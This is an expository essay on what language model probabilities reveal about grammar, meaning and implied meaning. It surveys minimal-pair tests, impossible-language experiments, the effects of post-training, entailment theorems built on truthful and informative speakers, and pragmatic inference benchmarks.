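Suppose speakers make an error once in 100 sentences and there are ten possible errors, so that the correct wording is 1,000 times as probable as any one faulty version. Suppose also that speakers mean to say that the moon emerges in one sentence in a million, and that several moons emerge in one in ten billion. "The moon emerge" then has a probability of about one in a billion, ten times that of the grammatical "The moons emerge". Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 also gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than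 "The moons emerge".

A model can therefore look ignorant of grammar when the sentences being compared also differ in other ways. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia", so a model may assign the second sentence a higher probability. Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. As they had predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the differences within pairs correlated with people's judgments of acceptability. No single probability cut-off separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones across the whole collection.

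Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, are more sceptical. They gave eight models 50 sets of sentences with different endings. In one set, John was craving a glass of "cold water", "cold beer", "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, which is higher for less probable sentences. If surprisal reflected grammaticality, "water cold" should have scored highest. But endings like "cold laptops" scored higher in all eight models. Endings like "cold tears" did not differ significantly from the ungrammatical ones in seven models and scored higher in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues compare the usual test to judging the salt in a dish from a diner's grimace, which too much oregano would also cause.

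The results from Leivada and colleagues rule out using low probability alone as a sign of bad grammar, but Hu and colleagues also reject that use, and their account predicts those results. A sentence saying that John was craving a glass of laptops is improbable because hardly anyone wants to convey that message. "Water cold" has the same message as "cold water" and differs only in form, so we can still learn something about the model's knowledge of form by comparing their probabilities.

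Even a well-matched minimal pair may not isolate grammar, because a corpus contains several language varieties. "She don't know" is grammatical in many dialects of English but less common than "She doesn't know" in edited prose. A model fitted to mostly edited prose will give "She don't know" a lower probability, and a test based on standard English will count that as knowledge of grammar. A minimal pair measures how common a form is in the corpus once the message is fixed. For most pairs in standard English, the more common form is also the grammatical one, but this may not hold for a less common variety.

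### Strings and structure

Many linguists doubt that a model trained on strings can learn grammar at all. The argument intensified in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* after Futrell and Mahowald published an article in favour of using language models in linguistics. A commentary by Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), *Large language models are not about natural language*, calls the models "useless for linguistics". They argue that human language is a system inside the mind that builds thoughts with a hierarchical structure, in which phrases contain other phrases, whereas language models calculate probabilities for flat strings of words. The models also need enormous amounts of text and electricity, while a child learns from relatively little speech with a brain that uses about 20 watts.

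Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that a system can learn from strings and still represent hierarchical structure. Children hear a stream of sound, but nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. Linguists have long used probabilistic grammars that are hierarchical and assign probabilities to strings. Chomsky showed in the 1950s that simple statistical models of word sequences could not capture English, but Futrell and Mahowald think it is a mistake to apply that result to modern networks, which are much more powerful.

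To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Moving the first "is" would give the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule is hierarchical, because it moves the main clause's verb rather than the first verb in the sentence. In a 2018 experiment by McCoy and co-authors, networks trained to form questions learned to move the first verb. Ahuja and co-authors later used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the hierarchical rule.

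Verb agreement is another test, because the noun nearest the verb may not be its subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", not "cabinet". Ladyman and Nefdt describe a 2016 study in which Linzen and co-authors trained a network to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. It was right 99 per cent of the time overall, and 82 per cent with as many as four misleading nouns between subject and verb. Researchers have also changed how networks handle grammar by altering their internal activity, which is better evidence of structure than correct output alone.

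Futrell and Mahowald have the stronger argument on this point. Whether a network represents hierarchical structure is an empirical question, and experiments suggest that networks often do. Futrell and Mahowald concede that the models' analyses of sentences are sometimes wrong and that linguistic theory still gives the best description of what speakers know. Bolhuis and colleagues make a better case about children. A model trained on trillions of words doesn't show how a child learns a language from millions, and Futrell and Mahowald want more research on models trained with human amounts of data.

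### Impossible languages

Bolhuis and colleagues have another objection, which concerns whole languages. No known language has a rule that puts "not" in the third position after the verb, whatever the words in between. Rules in human languages depend on phrases and don't count words. Some linguists call languages with counting rules "impossible", because they believe that people cannot acquire them in the normal way. If a network learned them as easily as English, its success with English would tell us little about why human languages have the rules they do. (Leivada and colleagues use "impossible" differently, for strings that break the rules of a real language.)

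In 2024, Kallini and co-authors trained small versions of GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it. One version moved verb endings several words to the right, giving "He clean his very messy bookshelf s". Others reversed part of the text or shuffled the words. Every altered version was harder for the models to learn than English, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts new text less well.

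Bowers objected to this result, pointing out that the hardest version had its words in random order and so was not a language of any kind, and said that most of the other differences were small. Hunter objected to the comparison involving verb endings. In the control version, the ending came right after the verb, so the networks might have had trouble with the distance rather than the counting. A fairer control would have separated the verb and its ending by a phrase instead of a fixed number of words.

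Other experiments gave less clear results. Bolhuis and colleagues cite two, by Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) and Ziv and co-authors (2025), in which models learned reversed English just as well as ordinary English. Yang and co-authors (2025) tested a range of languages and found that GPT-2 usually learned real ones better than altered ones, but it had a lower perplexity on an altered version of Italian than on real Italian.

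The mathematics of the loss supports Bowers on random shuffling. Shuffling makes a text less predictable, so even a perfect predictor would do worse on it. Reversing a text loses no information, so a perfect predictor would have the same loss in either direction, and any gap must come from how a particular network learns. The reversed and displaced versions are therefore better tests, and the evidence from them is mixed.

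Futrell and Mahowald think that networks learn English more easily than altered versions of it partly because words that help to predict each other tend to be close together in English. Leivada and colleagues doubt that this makes the altered languages impossible for a network in the way they might be for a person. Keeping related words close helps people because their memory is limited, but a network can still use words that a person would have forgotten.

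It isn't certain that people fail the test either. In a 2003 study by Musso and co-authors, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Bolhuis and colleagues emphasise that activity in a brain network that includes Broca's area, which is important for language, was inhibited only for the impossible rules. People may therefore learn such rules as puzzles. A test that measures only how well a learner does could not detect this difference, in a person or in a model.

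These experiments are more relevant to whether networks resemble the human capacity for language than to whether a model trained on English has learned English. A network that could have learned backwards English equally well may still have learned ordinary English.

### Models of a language, in part

A model can therefore be informative about a language even if it doesn't work the way a speaker's mind does. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, describe current models as showing how something could happen, not how it does. If a network learns a grammatical pattern without a certain built-in rule, the rule isn't necessary for learning the pattern, though children might still rely on it. They compare this to a simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which neighbourhoods became segregated although each resident had only a mild preference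 for similar neighbours. The simulation showed that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, but it didn't show what had caused segregation in any real city.

Ladyman and Nefdt accept Veres's claim that language models are good models of their corpora, but they don't think it settles whether the models also learn the language. A model that also predicts text from outside the corpus is, to that extent, a model of wider usage, even if it has some of the corpus's biases. A corpus is predictable only because it has some structure, and that structure must depend at least partly on the language its authors were using.

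Scientific models are often partial in this way. Ptolemy's model of the solar system, which put the Earth at the centre, predicted the positions of the planets quite well, so it captured real regularities while being wrong about the causes. Ladyman and Nefdt place language models somewhere between Ptolemy's model and Kepler's, which described the planets' orbits around the Sun but not the force of gravity.

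Their position fits the evidence better than either extreme, though how good a model is depends on which variety of the language someone wants to study. Grindrod's argument lacked a test, and predicting text from outside the corpus provides one. A model trained mostly on edited American prose may predict British newspapers well but fail on text messages in Scots.

### What the probabilities represent after post-training

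Ladyman and Nefdt also point out that Veres was wrong to call the corpus a model's only resource, because developers later train it with human feedback. This training changes what the model's probabilities mean. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish three things the probabilities might represent: how often people would continue a text in a certain way, how good an answer is, and how likely an event is in the world.

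Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but 75 per cent of written reports of its tosses say "heads", because people find heads more worth mentioning. The three quantities are then all different:

- A base model that matches the text distribution should continue "The coin landed on" with "heads" 75 per cent of the time.
- The probability of the event is 60 per cent.
- A system that has to predict the next toss, and wants to be right as often as possible, should say "heads" every time. It will be right 60 per cent of the time. If it said "heads" only 60 per cent of the time, it would be right just 52 per cent of the time.

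Post-training pushes a model towards the last of these. Developers reward the model for answers that people prefer, and if that reward were all that mattered, the model would do best by always giving the single best answer. In practice, developers also penalize it for moving too far from the original model, so some variety survives.

The same sentence can therefore have different probabilities depending on how a researcher presents it. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a base model should continue with "are" about as often as writers do. If a researcher instead asks which word is most likely to come next, and "are" is the most common continuation, the best answer is "are" every time, even if writers use it only half the time. Hu and Levy compared the two methods in 2023 and assumed a perfect model would give the same probabilities in both. Wagner and Abend argue it shouldn't, so a gap between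 the two sets of probabilities isn't necessarily a fault in the model.

Post-training also complicates tests of grammar that use string probabilities. Hu and colleagues' formula describes how people produce text, so it applies most directly to base models. Four of the eight models that Leivada and colleagues tested had gone through post-training. The base models gave much the same results, so post-training doesn't explain their findings. In general, though, a low probability from a chat assistant may mean only that the sentence would be a poor answer.

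Wagner and Abend think the best way to get an event's probability from a model is to ask for it in words. A model that has learned about the coin can answer "60 per cent", even though it would predict heads every time and most reports in its corpus read "heads". It has to work out this probability, which differs from the frequencies in its training text, and it may get it wrong. A linguist who wants to know how often people use a phrase should instead measure a base model's probabilities, because post-training has moved a chat assistant's probabilities away from those frequencies.

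## How sentence probabilities can reveal what sentences mean

A base model's probabilities can tell a linguist how often people use a phrase, and might also reveal something about what it means. In *Distributional Structure* (1954), the linguist Zellig Harris asked whether a language has a structure that consists purely in which elements occur near which others. Linguists now call the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings the distributional hypothesis. Brunila and LaViolette's *What company do words keep?* (2022) recounts Harris's example that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" share nearly all their surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some. People make appointments with both oculists and lawyers, but only an oculist is likely to come up in a sentence about new glasses. Harris also knew that surroundings can mislead. Someone who says they "bumped into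 a pole" may have hit a post or met a Polish person.

Textbooks usually cite Harris together with the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". But Firth was describing only one of several kinds of meaning, and he thought linguists should always start from the situation in which people speak, including the objects around them. He would have counted the crane and the half-built wall as part of the company that "Slab!" keeps. Harris thought linguistics could do without such objects, so a model trained on text alone is closer to Harris's programme than to Firth's.

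A network trained to predict the next word can learn similarities of this kind without being explicitly trained to find them. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers a large table recording whether each word ever follows each context in the training text. The entries for "oculist" and "eye-doctor" would be almost the same. The paper shows that the main patterns of variation across the table (its principal components) correspond to concepts that a large network has learned, although no single entry represents a concept.

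Similar surroundings show that two words are related, but not how. "Hot" and "cold" can both follow "The soup is", though they are opposites. An early objection to Harris was that patterns of occurrence might show which sentences are well formed but could never show which sentences follow logically from others.

Pragmatics suggests an answer to this objection. Someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which tells the reader nothing new. "One is orange" is a much better continuation. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu et al., 2024) uses this example to explain how a learner could get from text to meaning. If people follow Grice's maxims and try to be truthful and informative, which sentences they put together depends on what the sentences mean.

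### A speaker who only tells the truth

In 2022 Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen turned this idea into a theorem. They started with a very simple speaker, who knows the facts and never says anything false. At each point the speaker chooses at random, with equal probabilities, among all the true sentences and stopping. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text starts with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y if and only if

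$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

Suppose that a third of speakers have no cats, a third have one and a third have two. They can say a ("I have at least one cat"), say b ("I have at least two cats") or stop. Someone with one cat has two truthful options, a and stopping, so the probability that they start by saying a twice is ½ × ½, or ¼. Someone with two cats has three options, so every pair of sentences has a probability of ⅓ × ⅓, or 1/9.

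| Cats | Truthful options | aa | ab | bb | ba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | a, stop | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | a, b, stop | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Average | | 13/108 | 4/108 | 4/108 | 4/108 |

Since p(ba) and p(bb) are both 4/108, having at least two cats entails having at least one. But p(ab) is 4/108 and p(aa) is 13/108, so having at least one doesn't entail having at least two.

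The theorem works because a speaker who has said x can always truthfully say x again, but can say y only if y is also true. The two probabilities therefore differ by exactly the contribution of the situations in which x is true and y is false:

$$p(xx) - p(xy) = \sum_{w:\ x \text{ true},\ y \text{ false}} \frac{P(w)}{n(w)^2}$$

Here P(w) is the probability of a situation w, and n(w) is the number of options the speaker has in it. In the example, the difference of 9/108 comes entirely from people with one cat. If no situation contributes to the difference, it is zero and x entails y. Contradictions are even easier to find. If x and y can't both be true, a truthful speaker never says both, so p(xy) is zero.

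The learner needs only the probabilities of a few strings, not how many cats anyone has or even that the sentences are about cats. But it does have to know that speakers choose their sentences this way, and real people don't. For example, someone who has said "I have at least two cats" is less likely to repeat it than to stop.

### A speaker who tries to be informative

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen's second speaker is closer to Grice's. This speaker prefers sentences that tell the listener more and take less effort to say. After saying x in a situation w, the speaker says y with a probability proportional to

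$$\exp\big(i(y \mid x, w) - c(y)\big)$$

where i is the information that y gives a listener who has already heard x, and c(y) is the cost of saying y, which is higher for long or complicated sentences. A false sentence counts as negative information.

For this speaker, if x entails y, then

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{stop})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{stop})}$$

The left side compares how often speakers who have said x go on to say y with how often they stop. If x entails y, saying y after x takes effort but gives the listener no new information. The same is true of saying y a second time, so the two ratios are equal.

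The cats illustrate this too. Suppose the listener starts out thinking that zero, one and two cats are equally likely, and the speaker has two. Saying "at least two" raises the listener's probability for the truth from a third to one, which multiplies the sentence's weight by 3. Saying "at least one" raises it only to a half, which multiplies the weight by 1.5. Suppose also that the effort of saying any sentence halves its weight, and that stopping has a weight of 1. Then "at least two" has a weight of 1.5 and "at least one" has a weight of 0.75.

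With these numbers, people who have said "at least two" go on to say "at least one" half as often as they stop. People who have said "at least one" also repeat it half as often as they stop, so the two sides match, as they should. The sides don't match in the other direction, because people who have said "at least one" go on to say "at least two" only 0.24 times as often as they stop, while people who have said "at least two" repeat it half as often as they stop.

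Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen originally stated that the ratios match only if x entails y, but later published a correction. Merrill, Wu and colleagues explain that the ratios can also match when y nearly contradicts x. In that case, speakers seldom say y because it is usually false, but when it is true, it is so informative that they are very likely to say it. These two effects can cancel out.

### How much text this would take

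These theorems apply to exact probabilities, which nobody has. Counting sentences in a corpus can't estimate them well, because most pairs of sentences have never occurred in any corpus. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen calculated how many training sentences would guarantee a reasonable estimate. They arrived at about 10 billion for four-word sentences, roughly the number GPT-3 was trained on, and about 10<sup>17</sup> for ten-word sentences, ten million times as many. If the world's eight billion people each said 1,000 words a day, they would need more than three centuries to say that many ten-word sentences.

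The number grows so fast because each extra word makes a given sentence about 21 times rarer, according to an estimate based on how well GPT-3 predicts English. A corpus of that size is guaranteed to be enough, and a smaller one might do, but counting is not a practical way to find entailments between ordinary sentences.

A neural network can estimate the probability of a new sentence from similar ones, so it doesn't rely on counting whole sentences. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen found some support for this in an artificial language with seven sentences and three possible situations. They generated up to ten million texts with their informative speaker. A simple statistical model based on runs of three sentences distinguished entailments better than raw counts from the same texts did.

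But training does little to correct a network's errors in the necessary probabilities. The equation depends on p(yy), and hardly anyone writes "I have a cat. I have a cat." A network could be wrong about such pairs by a factor of ten with almost no effect on its loss.

They also proved a more general result that doesn't require speakers to follow Grice. If any difference in what sentences entail would change the probability of at least one text, then the entailments can in principle be recovered from the exact probabilities. It would be surprising if human language failed such a weak condition. However, the proof doesn't provide a method, and there may be none that a computer could carry out. The learner would also have to know how meanings affect what people say. Sorower and colleagues' system for filling in football results had the same problem on a small scale, because it could correct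 for omissions only by making assumptions about why reporters leave things out.

### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues tested the equation on the smallest and largest public versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 1, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, twelve models with between 117 million and 70 billion parameters. They scored each pair of sentences by subtracting the logarithm of the equation's right side from the logarithm of its left side. In theory, the score should be about zero when the first sentence entails the second. They expected it to be higher for other pairs, because people prefer to say something new.

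They used almost 600,000 sentence pairs from four existing collections (RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI), in which people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. The score distinguished entailed pairs from the others much better than chance, but far from perfectly. However, entailed sentences scored higher than the others, not lower as expected, so the models treated them as more likely continuations.

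Contradictions can't explain this, since comparing only entailed and neutral pairs gave similar results. The reversed score also worked better in models that predicted text better. In copies of Pythia-12B saved throughout its training, performance on three of the four collections rose sharply after about a billion tokens.

One worry is that an entailed sentence often repeats words from the first sentence, and language models tend to repeat words. Merrill, Wu and colleagues compared their score with a baseline that used only length, which doesn't rule this out. Their smaller sets of artificial sentences are more helpful here, because they vary one feature at a time:

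| Feature | First sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Direction that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passives | Olivia saw Mia. | Mia was seen. | Olivia was seen. | Reversed |
| Datives | Liam baked Noah a cake. | Liam baked a cake. | Liam baked Noah. | Reversed |
| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed. | Some of the crops failed. | None of the crops failed. | Reversed |
| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed. | At least one of the crops failed. | At least three of the crops failed. | Mostly original |
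| Connectives | I saw James. | I saw James or Olivia. | I saw James and Olivia. | Original |

The passives are the best evidence for the reversed test, because the two continuations differ only in which name they repeat from the first sentence. The datives are weaker evidence, since "Liam baked Noah" would be strange after any sentence. The connectives behave as Grice would predict, since someone who has just said "I saw James" has no reason to add "I saw James or Olivia".

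To check whether the reversal came from the form of the equation, Merrill, Wu and colleagues also trained a small statistical model that learned its own weights for the four probabilities. Its only inputs were these probabilities. The learned weights mostly had the reversed signs, but the right side of the equation, where p(yy) appears, got less weight. The language models' tendency to copy earlier text may have made their estimates of p(yy) too high.

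*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) found that when context made an ordinary sentence implausible, the probabilities of the crucial word reflected this well, with scores of around 95 per cent, but the probability of the whole sentence did not reliably reflect it. A score based on whole sentences may therefore miss some of what a model has learned.

Keeping the second sentence the same and varying the first would also help. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) sets out such a design for judgements of truth. It compares a hypothesis on its own with that hypothesis after an irrelevant statement, after a premise that entails it and after the denial of that premise. The model should never assign the hypothesis a higher probability after the denial than after the premise. Because the hypothesis never changes, its wording can't explain a difference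 between the results.

### Why people say what they have already implied

Merrill, Wu and colleagues suspected that the test came out reversed because people are more redundant than the theory allows, so they looked for sentences that the five sentences before them already entailed. They kept only those that two automatic classifiers both picked out and that then passed a strict check by hand. They rejected a sentence about a motoring club having over 230,000 members, for example, because the text before it gave the number only as "around 230,000".

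| Source | Sentences entailed by the preceding text |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.24% |
| Books | 0.27% |
| Reuters news | 0.38% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.50% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 0.82% |
| Multi-News, a collection of news articles | 1.88% |

They estimated that a perfectly informative speaker would produce such sentences at most once in every e<sup>10</sup> sentences, or about 0.0045 per cent of the time, which they round to 0.001 per cent. This assumes the speaker could always have said something else of the same length that carried ten nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). That assumption is a rough guess, but the rates in real text are at least 50 times higher.

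About 44 per cent of the redundant sentences repeated something the writer had already said. One reviewer complained that a beer had come with a lemon in it and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36 per cent or so were summaries or conclusions. A Wikipedia article on the extinct animal *Glaucosaurus* explained why it could not belong to one group and then concluded that it probably belonged to another. A reader who knew these were the only two options could have worked that out.

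Speakers have reason to repeat themselves if listeners sometimes miss things. Merrill, Wu and colleagues worked out a version of the test for such speakers, which repeats the first sentence several times so that the listener can hardly have missed it. If this kind of repetition had caused the reversal, the new test should have worked in the original direction, but it still worked better reversed. The new test detected entailment more accurately than the first version. However, so did a test that only added blank spaces, so the improvement probably came from giving the network more steps of computation.

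They had more success with explanations. A conclusion is easier to understand after the reasons for it, so a speaker might give the reasons first and then the conclusion, even though the conclusion adds nothing new. In their revised theory, the score increases by the amount of effort the first sentence saves the listener in understanding the second. If it saves enough effort, entailed sentences become more likely instead of less.

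This account predicts that irrelevant material will weaken the effect. In "Olivia lives in Paris. James lives in Tokyo. Olivia lives in France", the sentence about James doesn't prepare the reader for the last one. As the researchers added more such sentences, the scores of entailed pairs fell in all the models with around 70 billion parameters, but the results for smaller models were inconsistent. The account is still incomplete because it doesn't specify how much the first sentence of a given pair should help the reader with the second, so it could fit a result in either direction.

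The reversal may also have less to do with redundancy than the researchers suggest. In the cat example, the informative speaker never says anything in order to repeat or explain, yet the entailed pair has the higher score. The speaker is unlikely to add "at least two" after "at least one", because someone with two cats would probably have said so at the start. The corpus study is better evidence that people are redundant, since it counts redundant sentences directly. Merrill, Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the models' probabilities may be wrong.

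*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examines lists in which the last item seems redundant. The second "France" adds nothing logically, but people do repeat an item like this in certain contexts. Twelve models from three families generally repeated the item in those contexts and not in control sentences, although most of the smallest ones, with under 400 million parameters, did worse. So the models had learned something about when redundancy is appropriate, rather than a rule against all redundancy.

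*Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (2025) finds that a model's probabilities also reflect differences in meaning between constructions that look alike. In "so tired that she fell asleep", the tiredness causes the sleep, while in "so sure that she was right", "that she was right" is what she believes. The paper detects such differences by changing the words around a construction and measuring how the model's predictions change. The results support Harris's more general idea, using a much better record of English than Harris could have had, though they don't test entailment.

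### Learning from assertions

Some text provides more direct evidence of meaning. Programmers write tests such as "assert x == 3", which make a program fail if the two sides differ. They normally expect these tests to pass, so each one is evidence that two expressions have the same value. Similarly, the English sentence "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" is evidence that "this cat" and "the cat that Mary owns" refer to the same cat.

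In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked whether evidence like this is enough to learn what all the expressions in a language mean. Their learner can pick any two expressions and any surrounding text, and ask an oracle whether the expressions have the same value there. After a finite number of questions, it must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't ask the oracle anything, then uses these representations to determine whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If it is always right, the learner has "emulated" the language's meanings. The representations need to show that "8" and "2+6" have the same value, but not which number "8" stands for.

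This is possible for any language that is "strongly transparent", meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Simple arithmetic is an example. The learner goes through a list of all possible strings, starting with the shortest, and checks whether each one equals "2+6". It stops at "8" and uses that string's position in the list as its representation of "2+6". It also stops at "8" for "3+5", so the two expressions get the same representation. The search always ends, because the expression itself is somewhere on the list.

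The method fails when an expression's value can change with context, as the values of variables do in a program and those of pronouns do in English. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues built a family of languages that each contain a secret number M, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages check whether some ordinary number n is less than M. The learner has to represent this check and the word "True" in a way that shows, for every n, whether the two have the same value.

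Suppose the learner asks about 1, 10 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. M could be 1,001 or infinite. The answers so far are the same in both cases, so the learner's representations must be the same too. But the check for n = 1,001 fails if M is 1,001 and succeeds if M is infinite. The same problem arises if the learner asks about larger numbers, because it has to stop at some point. Therefore, no program can emulate every language in the family.

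This limit concerns learning the rules of a language, while Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling concerns recovering what someone meant by a single utterance. A learner could overcome this limit if it were allowed to keep revising its answer. It would assume that M is infinite until it found a number for which the check fails, then revise its answer and be right from then on, which is all that Gold's game requires. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues point out that the problem is also easy if the programs contain only numbers up to some maximum. For numbers up to a million, about 20 questions are enough, because each can halve the remaining possibilities.

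The impossibility comes from requiring perfect answers about an unlimited range of cases after a limited number of questions. People might not meet that standard either. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues say their definition allows no mistakes and that they haven't proved anything about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder to emulate than code.

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained a network with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 on 819 million lines of an artificial language of logic. Each line stated that two formulas have the same truth value, such as "(true and false) = (false or false)", but no line stated outright that a formula was true. A small classifier then used the network's internal activations for two new formulas to predict whether their values were the same, and was right 98.8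 per cent of the time.

Next, the researchers changed the meanings so that "not true" reversed the meaning of "true" in certain other parts of a formula. The classifier's accuracy fell to 79.9 per cent. When they instead compared the probabilities the network gave to "true" and "false" in a suitable gap, the network's average accuracy fell only from 97.0 to 91.1 per cent. This accuracy varied a lot with the form of the question. So dependence on context made the meanings harder to learn, but the network still learned most of them.

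The classifier's accuracy also depended on which kinds of lines the training text included. When each pair of formulas appeared in only one order, the classifier did no better than chance. Adding lines in which a formula equals itself raised its accuracy to 92.7 per cent, and adding every pair in reverse order as well raised it to 98.8 per cent. Ordinary text has few lines of the kind that helped most, because people who are trying to be informative seldom write that a thing is itself.

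Wu and colleagues also tested whether language models capture when two expressions for the same thing are interchangeable. Superman and Clark Kent are the same person, but "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false. However, "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" must be true or false together. Classifiers trained on the activations of GPT-2 and BERT could not predict whether replacing a name with a description could change the truth of sentences that combined a verb like "believe" or "want" with an ordinary one. Their accuracy was 50.4 per cent for GPT-2 and 51.0 per cent for BERT.

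That is weak evidence about what can be learned from text. Both are small, early networks, and the researchers think that people without training would probably miss the distinction too. A failed classifier also doesn't prove that the information is missing. In the experiment with logic, a network trained to fill in missing words did no better than chance on one version of the classifier test, but was right 95.4 per cent of the time when the researchers tested its predictions directly.

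### What entailment captures and what it leaves out

On one view in the philosophy of language, understanding a sentence means knowing what it entails and what entails it. Someone who knew every entailment in English would also know which sentences are equivalent and which contradict each other. If this view is right, the theorems show that the probabilities of text contain much of what sentences mean, even if real models recover it imperfectly.

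But the equations pick out a slightly broader relation than entailment, because they reflect only situations that speakers encounter or believe in. If no speaker ever came across a dog that weighed more than a tonne, the probabilities would be the same as if "Rex is a dog" entailed "Rex weighs less than a tonne", although this is a fact about dogs and not about the word "dog". In a community where everyone believed that whales were fish, "It's a whale" would seem to entail "It's a fish". A learner would need other evidence to separate what words mean from what everyone who uses them believes.

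Human judgements of entailment also mix these things. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch distinguish entailments from presuppositions, implicatures and inferences that depend on knowledge of the world. They discuss examples from the PASCAL test of textual entailment that don't fit any of these categories. RTE, one of the collections that Merrill, Wu and colleagues used, comes from the same series of tests, so their results partly reflect what readers are willing to infer.

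Some differences in meaning don't affect entailment. "Two plus two is four" and "There is no largest prime number" are both true in every possible situation, so each entails the other, but they are about different things. "She is rich but honest" is true in the same situations as "She is rich and honest", although "but" suggests that the combination is surprising. An implicature can also be the main point of an utterance even though the words don't entail it, as with the referee who praised a candidate's English and attendance.

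Entailments also don't determine what words refer to. If everyone swapped the words "cat" and "dog", along with all the other words that apply to only one of the two animals, "I have at least two cats" would still entail "I have at least one cat", even though both sentences would now be about dogs.

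## How well models recover implied meaning

People use "I have to work" to turn down invitations, but the sentence doesn't entail a refusal. A listener has to infer the refusal by considering why someone would give that reply to an invitation. Researchers have tested language models on many inferences of this kind. The best recent models do very well on short invented stories, but results on real conversation are mixed and depend a good deal on the scoring method.

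### From an exchange to a score

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, built a test from 600 short exchanges in which the reply implies "yes" or "no". In one, Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan answers that he has to work. The researchers wrote two reports of the exchange, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes". A model gets the item right if it gives the first report a higher probability. Since the reports differ only in their last word, this happens only if the model finds "no" more likely than "yes" there. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and people averaged 86.2 per cent.

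This method can hide some of what a model has learned. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent after "I'd love to" and 60 per cent after "I have to work". It has taken the reply into account, but it still gets the second item wrong because it leans towards "yes" in general. A solved example in the prompt can help. A single example raised the score of one model, Cohere-command, from 60.2 to 72.8 per cent. Examples with random answers worked as well, so they were probably showing the model the format of the task, not how to interpret replies.

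Other tests offer a choice of interpretations. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) uses an item in which Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" The right answer is that she wants him to take the garbage out. One wrong answer is the literal one, that she wants to know his plans. Two others are only loosely related to the story, such as that she wants him to bring his friends over. A model's wrong choice shows whether it took the question literally or made a different mistake.

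A right answer doesn't show how the model reached it. People in stories who say they have to work seldom turn up at the party, so a model could associate the phrase with "no" without using any information about Juan. An inference about a speaker should change with what the listener knows about him. If Juan is a barman and the party is at his bar, "I have to work" means he will be there. Similarly, a teacher who says "Some of them passed" implies that others failed if she has marked all the exams, but not if she is halfway through the pile. A model that merely associates "some" with "not all" would treat both cases alike.

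When Hu and colleagues removed the stories that gave context, accuracy fell most for irony, in both people and models. A reader can't tell that "Oh, it is so pleasant here" is ironic without knowing, for instance, that the speaker's children are fighting in the back of the car. Accuracy fell less for indirect requests, probably because some of them, like "I am getting cold", are so conventional that they need little context. When the researchers instead shuffled the words of the stories, the models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor, so individual words must have given away many of the answers.

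### Early results

Ruis and colleagues compared base models with models that had gone through different kinds of further training. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Model | Further training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | none | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| Cohere, 52 billion | none | 58.5 | 65.1 |
| Cohere-command, 52 billion | a separate instruction for each example | 60.2 | 75.4 |
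| Flan-T5, 11 billion | one instruction for each set of tasks | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4 | details unpublished | 81.8 | 82.0 |

Instruction tuning mattered more than size. With five examples, Cohere-command, the instruction-tuned version of the Cohere base model, beat both that base model and GPT-3, which is more than three times as large. The kind of tuning mattered too. Flan-T5 did little better than the base models, and BlenderBot, which was tuned on dialogue, scored only about 53 per cent.

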